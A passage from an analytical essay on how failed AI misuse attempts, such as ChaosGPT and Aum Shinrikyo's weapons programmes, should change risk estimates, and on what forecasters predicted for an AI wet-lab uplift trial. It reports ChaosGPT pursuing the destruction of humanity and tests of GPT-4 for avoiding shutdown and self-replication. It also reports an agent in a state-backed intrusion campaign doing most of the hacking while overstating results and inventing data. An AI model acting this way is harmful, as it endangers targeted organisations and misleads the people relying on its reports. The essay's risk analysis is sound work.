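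The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and planned to gain power by manipulating people, but only within the law. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) implies that it used the newer GPT-4. If The Decoder is right, the run did not test the best model available at the time.

### A joke or a warning?

Vice's follow-up article, *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, concluded from the video that "we do not currently have much to fear" from easily accessible AI tools. Futurism found it "refreshing" that the program fell so far short of its goal, but found the human motives behind it worrying.

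The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons. But it also called the episode an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people are able to do something harmful and only one of them has to go ahead. If someone builds an AI system capable of severe harm, only one person needs to ask it to cause that harm. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) likewise warns that malicious people could deliberately give advanced AI systems undesirable goals.

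Both readings can be right, because one is about what public AI tools could do in 2023 and the other is about what people will ask better tools to do. The second is persuasive largely because there are so many users. If each of ten million users independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving an agent such a goal, at least one of them would almost certainly do it.

ChaosGPT is weak evidence that anyone wanted its goal carried out. Its creator ran it for an audience, using software with no realistic chance of success, and may have meant it as a joke. Far fewer people may be willing to give the same instruction to a system that could carry it out.

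### How much should one failure change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For a failed attempt at harm, the rule can take this form:

odds that the system is harmless, after the failure = odds before × likelihood ratio

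A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a harmless system would fail divided by the chance that a dangerous one would. If the two chances are nearly equal, the ratio is close to 1 and the failure hardly changes the odds.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and someone runs a stunt like ChaosGPT with each of the 1,000. The stunt fails 99.9% of the time with a harmless system, which might occasionally appear to succeed by luck. It fails 95% of the time with a dangerous system, because the person running it uses so little of what the system can do. A serious test fails 99% of the time with a harmless system but only 30% of the time with a dangerous one.

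| | Harmless systems that fail, out of 900 | Dangerous systems that fail, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system that failed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt | 899 | 95 | 1.05 | 9.6% |
| Serious test | 891 | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3% |

Before either test, each system had a 10% chance of being dangerous. The failed stunt lowers that to 9.6%, and the failed serious test lowers it to 3.3%. A failure is therefore informative only if a dangerous system would probably have succeeded.

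About 24 failed stunts would provide as much evidence as one failed serious test, but only if the stunts were independent. If they all used the same crude software, they would probably all fail for the same reason, and the later failures would add almost no evidence.

A successful stunt would be much more informative than a failed one. It would happen with 5% of the dangerous systems and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so a single success would raise the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 85%. People can therefore treat ChaosGPT's failure as almost meaningless and still say, without contradicting themselves, that its success would have alarmed them.

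OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more careful test from about the same time. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, connected early versions of the model to a simple program that let them run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of themselves. The researchers tested whether these versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found them ineffective at these tasks.

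That was better evidence than ChaosGPT's failure, because the researchers had chosen tasks relevant to the danger and were trying to find out what the model could do. But they had not tested the final version, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the tasks. According to the report, a reliable judgement would require both. If a dangerous model had a 70% chance of failing such limited tests, instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4.

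### Which causes of failure will last?

An agent can fail for several reasons, and some of them disappear much faster than others.

| Cause of failure | Did it affect ChaosGPT? | What would remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Yes | A better model |
| Poor elicitation | Yes, it relied on simple, general-purpose software | More work on the tools and instructions, even with the same model |
| Unserious operator | Probably | A different person |
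| Missing access | Yes, it had a web connection and a new Twitter account | Money, materials, equipment or an accomplice |
| Working defences | Slightly, since the second agent would not help | A way round them, or neglect by the people who maintain them |

Hendrycks and colleagues noted that ChaosGPT could not form good long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. These are mostly weaknesses of the model and its software, so they are weak evidence that the risk will stay low. By December 2026, agents could take over a hardened test network without human help, though nobody has shown that they could carry out a plan like ChaosGPT's.

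Even if the technology doesn't improve, the next person to try may have a more achievable goal, spend months on it and correct the agent when it goes wrong. A stunt by someone who gave up after one video provides very little information about the next person's chances of succeeding.

Lack of access may remain an obstacle for longer with biological weapons, which require a laboratory, than with cyberattacks, which may take only an internet connection and some money to begin.

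Defences can last for years if they are maintained, but ChaosGPT's encounter with the second agent is a poor example of such a defence. Both agents apparently ran on GPT-3.5. The second agent refused to research weapons, but ChaosGPT had already accepted the goal of destroying humanity, so the model's safety training worked unreliably.

### When every attempt has failed

ChaosGPT was a single attempt. If many attempts have all failed, a shortcut from statistics gives a rough upper limit on the success rate. Suppose each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is

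(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is about *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to about 5% when *pn* is 3. So if the true success rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The "rule of three" therefore uses 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the success rate. After 100 failures the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 about 0.3%.

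Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for shorter series, and for a single failed attempt it gives an upper bound of 95%. ChaosGPT's failure alone therefore rules out only a success rate above 95%.

Nobody thought ChaosGPT's chances were anywhere near that high, because they had other information about what such software could do. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that information in the calculation, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". Including it avoids the absurdly high bound and also shows how little one failure adds. Suppose other evidence suggests a success rate of about 1%, and an analyst gives that evidence as much weight as 100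 attempts. One failure then lowers the estimate to about 0.99%, and 100 failures lower it to 0.5%.

The number of attempts matters even when the upper bound on the success rate is low. For example, 1,000 failures cannot rule out a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, if 10,000 people tried each year, 30 would succeed.

The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which stops being true when a better model comes out. Suppose 300 attempts have failed, 50 with each of six successive models. Pooling them gives a bound of 1%. The bound for the newest model alone is about 6%, and there is no bound for the next model, which nobody has tried. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the UK institute's hardest cyber range put no bound on its successors' chance of success.

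Whether old failures remain relevant depends on their cause. If all 300 people failed because no supplier would sell to them, a better model might make little difference, and the 1% bound would still be a reasonable guide as long as suppliers kept refusing. If they failed because the model gave them bad advice, the count should restart with each model that gives better advice.

Researchers also need to know how many attempts there have been. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm when a study reports none, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions are hard to answer about attempted attacks, because most people who fail have no reason to announce it and a successful spy may never be discovered.

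### A group that kept failing

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources and determination than the creator of ChaosGPT. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. The main account of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, which is based on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders.

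Between 1990 and 1993, Aum tried several times to cause mass casualties with biological material, apparently without harming anyone. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* argues that the group probably failed at an early stage and would probably have failed at a later one anyway. Bleek, who worked on the early part of the Danzig study, concludes that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest.

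Aum was also developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced its biological ones. Its two large chemical attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report republished by CNAS, the think tank that produced the study.

An observer in 1993 who knew about all of Aum's failures would have had good evidence that the group could not make an effective biological weapon. The failures were much weaker evidence that it could not kill many people, because it had other methods to try. AI assessments can underestimate risk in a similar way if they treat an agent's failure at one task as evidence about everything its operator might do.

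Learning that a group has attempted mass murder should greatly raise an observer's estimate of its intent, even if the failure lowers the estimate of its ability. Bleek notes that repeated failures did not deter Aum, and that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. He concludes that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones.

Hardly anyone outside the group could have drawn these conclusions. The authorities did not notice the 1990 attempts. In 1993, neighbours complained about a smell from one of Aum's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack. An official count of failed biological attacks made before then would have been too low.

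Danzig compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many attempts come to nothing and then "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". The comparison fits Aum, which we know eventually killed people. It is less useful for deciding whether a new threat is real, because it assumes that at least one chamber is loaded. Someone who didn't know whether the gun was loaded would be right to feel somewhat reassured by each harmless shot. Ten harmless shots, with a fresh spin before each, would favour an empty gun over a six-chamber gun with one bullet by about six to one.

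### An unreliable agent that still broke in

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which an agent made many mistakes but some attacks still succeeded. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

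The agent frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. (People do this too: Aum's leaders often exaggerated their weapons projects' progress to please the head of the group.)

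The operation failed against most of its targets, so someone who saw only part of it could easily have thought it was failing overall. If "a handful" means four of the 30, a person who looked at three random targets would have had a 64% chance of seeing no successful intrusion. But a spy does not need to get into every target, and a false report does little harm if someone can check it quickly. The same rate of false reports would do much more harm in a biological project, where checking a claim might take weeks of work.

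Outside experts disagreed with Anthropic about how independent the agent was. One expert told Live Science that parts of the account seemed believable, including the invented findings and the low share of successful attacks, but said Anthropic might have overstated the autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the case looked more like a hybrid, with the AI coordinating work under human direction. According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

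If people did more of the work than Anthropic thought, the case is weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone. It would still show that an operation can succeed despite an unreliable agent when competent people supervise it. ChaosGPT had no such supervision. We can learn little from the case about what a novice could have achieved in 2025, because this group was well resourced and professionally organised.

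In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using the operating model it had described in November 2025, when state spies were using it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) gives the example of a lone activist who targeted European political parties. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all of the work. Like the biology cases in the same report, these cases are notable rather than typical. Still, anyone who expected in 2025 that the agent's mistakes would keep less skilled attackers out would have been proved wrong within a year.

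### Why near misses make people confident

People may take more comfort from a failed attempt than the evidence justifies. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure partly by luck, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

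In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was reasonable, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small. But their analysis suggested that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, Bayesian updating does not explain their riskier choices.

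Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but didn't because of luck. ChaosGPT does not qualify, because it could not have destroyed humanity even with luck. Aum's biological attacks probably don't qualify either, if Bleek is right that several separate obstacles stood in the way. Calling these cases near misses might make people more careful, but it would mislead them about why the attempts failed.

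An attack on a company may fail because an employee happens to notice something odd. The company's managers may remember that their defences held, although the same attack might succeed the following week. To learn from the failure, they would need to find out whether the employee was lucky or whether their procedures make such discoveries likely.

### When repeated failure should reassure

Failure is much more reassuring when capable people have tried hard. Aum had money, scientists and several years. Suppose a group like that would fail 20% of the time if biological weapons were easy to make, and 95% of the time if they were hard. Its failure would then favour "hard" by nearly five to one, making it stronger evidence than the serious test in the earlier example. The slow progress of state programmes with trained staff also suggests that these weapons are hard to make.

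How far to trust this depends on how competent the group was. Bleek thinks incompetence caused Aum's troubles as much as the difficulty of the work did, and the head of its biological programme had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology. If a group this incompetent would have failed at an easy task 60% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.6. Bleek also warns against generalising from a single, very strange case.

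The long absence of attacks is also evidence about the risk. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that in the years after Aum's attacks, senior US figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without an attack on the scale they feared. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% a year, the chance of 25 years without one would have been 7%, compared with 78% if it had been 1% a year. The quiet years are therefore about eleven times as likely under the lower figure, but they cannot show that the chance will stay the same once AI models improve.

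Under Bayes' rule, if a successful attack would make an AI system seem more dangerous, a failed one has to make it seem at least slightly less dangerous. People who worry about AI misuse sometimes risk making their claim impossible to test by treating a success as proof of danger and a failure as a warning of it, so that no result could count against them. In the stunt example, a success would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 85%, while a failure would lower it to 9.6%. Successes are so rare that these two changes cancel out when weighted by how likely each result is.

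The Center for AI Safety treats ChaosGPT as evidence of what people will ask agents to do, and accepts that the agent was incapable. That failure alone doesn't show that agents are becoming capable. Anyone making that claim would need to show that agents now get further on the same task than they used to, or that a cause of earlier failures is gone.

Researchers can avoid much of the argument by stating before a test what each result would mean. For example, they could agree to lower their estimate of the risk from a current model if a skilled team makes no progress after three months of using it without safeguards and with the access a real attacker would have. They could also agree on how long the lower estimate should stand before a new model requires another test.

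## Have trial results made forecasts of harm better or worse?

Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 77 people to predict them. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They also estimated the risk of a disastrous disease outbreak and said how different trial results would change that estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

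The trial corrected a large error about what novices can do in a laboratory, but it is much harder to tell whether the trial improved anyone's forecast of harm.

### What people expected from the trial

Most respondents overestimated how many novices would complete the three core tasks, both with and without AI. The table gives each group's median forecast and the uplift those medians imply.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
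|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists overshot the most, but their forecasts implied the smallest relative uplift, which was also the closest to the result. They seem to have misjudged beginners' ability more than how much AI would help them. The weapons scientists who at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that a terrorist group could easily do their work may have made a similar mistake.

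The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the four comparisons they tested. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples. Superforecasters were therefore probably more accurate than virologists in this trial, but one trial is weak evidence that they would be again.

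The trial is strong evidence against the forecast success rates. If AI users had a 16% chance of success, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. But the trial's interval for relative uplift reached 2.62, so it does not exclude even the 2.3 implied by the overall medians. Someone who expected AI to double a beginner's chances could still believe that, if they accepted that the chances were very low to begin with.

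The trial's planners had overestimated both rates too, and Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social-science experiments.

### Why the outbreak forecast moved so little

The survey's respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

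Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with lower estimates, which fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The counts are better evidence of a change than the medians. The survey report gives the starting median for all 77 people as 0.3%, but a footnote gives 0.2%, a difference as large as the reported fall. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the chance of at least 26 lowering them would have been less than 1%.

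However, the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and their estimates moved closer together. Some of those who lowered their estimates may have been responding to the other forecasts rather than to the trial results. Closer agreement doesn't mean the forecasts became more accurate.

Forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-reconstruction project fell much more than forecasts of a human-caused outbreak. That makes sense, because the outbreak forecasts also included accidents, such as laboratory leaks, and attacks by governments and trained scientists. A trial of beginners provides little information about any of these.

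The answers to the hypothetical questions fit a simple formula:

outbreak risk = *b* + *n* × (*s* / 5%)

Here *s* is the share of AI users who complete the core tasks, *n* is the risk that depends on novices' skill when *s* is 5%, and *b* is the risk from everything else. Setting *b* at 0.2% and *n* at 0.1% gives almost exactly the median answers.

| Assumed success with AI | Median outbreak forecast | Formula |
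|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The middle row is a fivefold uplift, since respondents assumed that only 5% would succeed without AI. On this reading, the outbreak forecast only roughly doubled because two-thirds of the original risk did not come from novices. If every AI user in a trial failed, the formula's estimate would fall only to 0.2%. The close fit is partly luck, because these are group medians and it is possible that no respondent reasoned this way.

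### Was the change justified?

The trial gave forecasters two reasons to lower their estimates. Beginners did worse without AI than most people had expected, which suggests that novices pose less danger, however AI develops. The models also helped less than expected, but they dated from mid-2025, and the outbreak question was about 2028.

By the formula, a person who expected 27% of AI users to succeed should have started at about 0.7% and come down to 0.3%. The median actually fell much less. Part of the difference may be reasonable, because the hypothetical questions were about a 2026 trial with newer models, which would be better evidence about 2028 than a 2025 trial.

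Respondents also predicted what would happen if researchers repeated the trial with up-to-date models. After learning the 2025 result, their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 forecast is only about double the 2025 rate, even with five more years of progress in AI.

Later evidence suggests the 2030 figure is low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled AI users' cloning work in 2025. With correct advice on one planning choice, perhaps 18 to 25 AI users would have finished cloning instead of 12. If the share who completed all the core tasks rose in the same proportion, it would go from 5.2% to about 8% to 11%. Correcting one known mistake could therefore be enough to reach the 2030 forecast. But only four AI users completed the core tasks, so this estimate is very rough, and users'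 lack of hands-on skill might keep the real figure lower.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial by early December 2026, so neither forecast can be scored yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists earlier uplift studies, including the Active Site trial and laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. The laboratory studies are far too small to test a forecast of 7%.

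Even an exact repeat of the trial would be a weak test. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 would have between two and ten successes (3% to 13%) about 95% of the time. If the true rate were already 11%, the group would still have ten or fewer successes about three-quarters of the time.

The outbreak forecast is even harder to score. A year without an outbreak is almost equally likely whether the annual risk is 0.2% or 0.3%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 3,000 years without an outbreak to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Readers therefore have to use the reasoning behind the forecast to judge whether the trial improved it.

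### How quickly a result goes out of date

The internet group's 6.6% should stay accurate for longer than the AI group's 5.2%. The internet group's result mostly reflects how hard the tasks are for beginners, which may not change much in a few years. The AI group's result also depends on the models and on how well people use them. Active Site calls its result a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later studies. It is likely to remain useful for much longer as a baseline than as an estimate of what AI can do.

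One way to measure how trial results age is to keep the task the same and change the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out a few months later. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

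That task took place entirely on a computer, so a biology trial might find a much smaller difference between the same two models. In cybersecurity, the weak results with 2025 chatbots were out of date within a year, once agents could complete attacks alone. Assessors could reasonably rely on a laboratory result for longer than a cyber result, but they would need new trials to know how much longer.

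### Forecasters' record on benchmarks

People who overestimated what novices would do with AI have often underestimated the AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a large 2022 tournament. Models did much better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated them the most. Superforecasters may expect less change than other people, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for the laboratory trial but less accurate for the AI tests.

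The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. Most thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The same experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. AI did reach it, but the median forecast in the later survey, before anyone had seen the trial results, was still 0.3%. The two surveys did not ask exactly the same question or have the same respondents, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible. Once models passed the test, people may have decided that passing meant less than they had thought. That could be a sensible correction or a way to avoid ever raising the estimate.

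More recent forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of AI research, and fairly close on two others. But on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the reasons they gave, some forecasters thought the test looked hard and did not extend the existing trend.

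No single correction would fix both kinds of error, because raising every forecast would have helped with the 2022 benchmark questions but made the laboratory forecasts worse. Forecasting the laboratory results also required a good estimate of what beginners can do, which nobody had measured on a large scale before 2025.

### Righetti's case for regular trials

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's authors, argues in the METR commentary for running such trials about twice a year, and more often later. Developers would still use written tests for each new model, and the trials would show whether those tests predicted how much the models help people in practice. If decisions ever required constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models came out.

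Even if trials ran twice a year, published results may still lag behind current models. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. If trials began every six months and took as long to run and report, the latest published result would always be about models that were current eight to 14 months earlier. Faster analysis would help as much as more frequent trials.

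Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten safeguards on its own service, but not on copies people have already downloaded. Righetti also excludes cases where the danger between two trials would be unacceptable.

The commentary recommends registering predictions before each trial, as the forecasting survey did, because people who are surprised by a result can otherwise persuade themselves that they expected it. The forecasters disagreed about how well beginners would do without AI and about how much AI would add. The internet group's result narrows the first disagreement, regardless of how later models perform.

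Righetti thinks companies should start building safeguards before a trial produces worrying results. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using filters early lets a company find their weaknesses and reduce the number of legitimate questions they block. Companies should also decide in advance which trial results would require reliable safeguards. Early filters will obstruct some scientists even if the danger never arrives, but a company that waits would have to build them in a hurry while its model is in use.

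Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory. A forecaster could predict the next trial's result perfectly and still be wrong about the risk, so companies and governments would need other evidence too.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before the release of its AI model Beam, in which novices wrote plans using either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial could not establish this, because it was too small for a statistically significant result and compared the models only with each other, so similar scores could also mean that both had helped equally. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

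### Questions that somebody can score

The outbreak question covers the harm people care about, but it combines many causes, and nobody will be able to score it well. A question about a future trial can be much more precise.

| What to specify | Outbreak question | A possible trial question |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | Adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience |
| Model date | Anything in use in 2028 | The best models released by 1 June 2027 |
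| Access | Not stated | Safety filters off, a stocked laboratory, eight weeks |
| Outcome | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, by accident or attack | Share who complete all three core tasks, with and without AI |

The answer can be completely different for different actors. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post, recommends studying realistic attackers, and Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. A forecast for novices should not be used for either group.

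Forecasting questions also need to specify the kind of AI access people have. A question that says only "with AI" could refer to a chatbot that refuses half the requests or to an agent connected to an automated laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as a guide to what people could do with better software built around the models.

In a survey about the outcome, researchers could ask about accidents and deliberate attacks separately, and then ask how much of the risk of attack depends on AI. Respondents would still be guessing about rare events, but readers could see which part of the estimate a laboratory trial had changed. The trial should be large enough to distinguish between the competing forecasts. With 500 people using AI, a true success rate of 7% would usually produce a result between 5% and 9%, and a true rate of 11% a result between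 8% and 14%.
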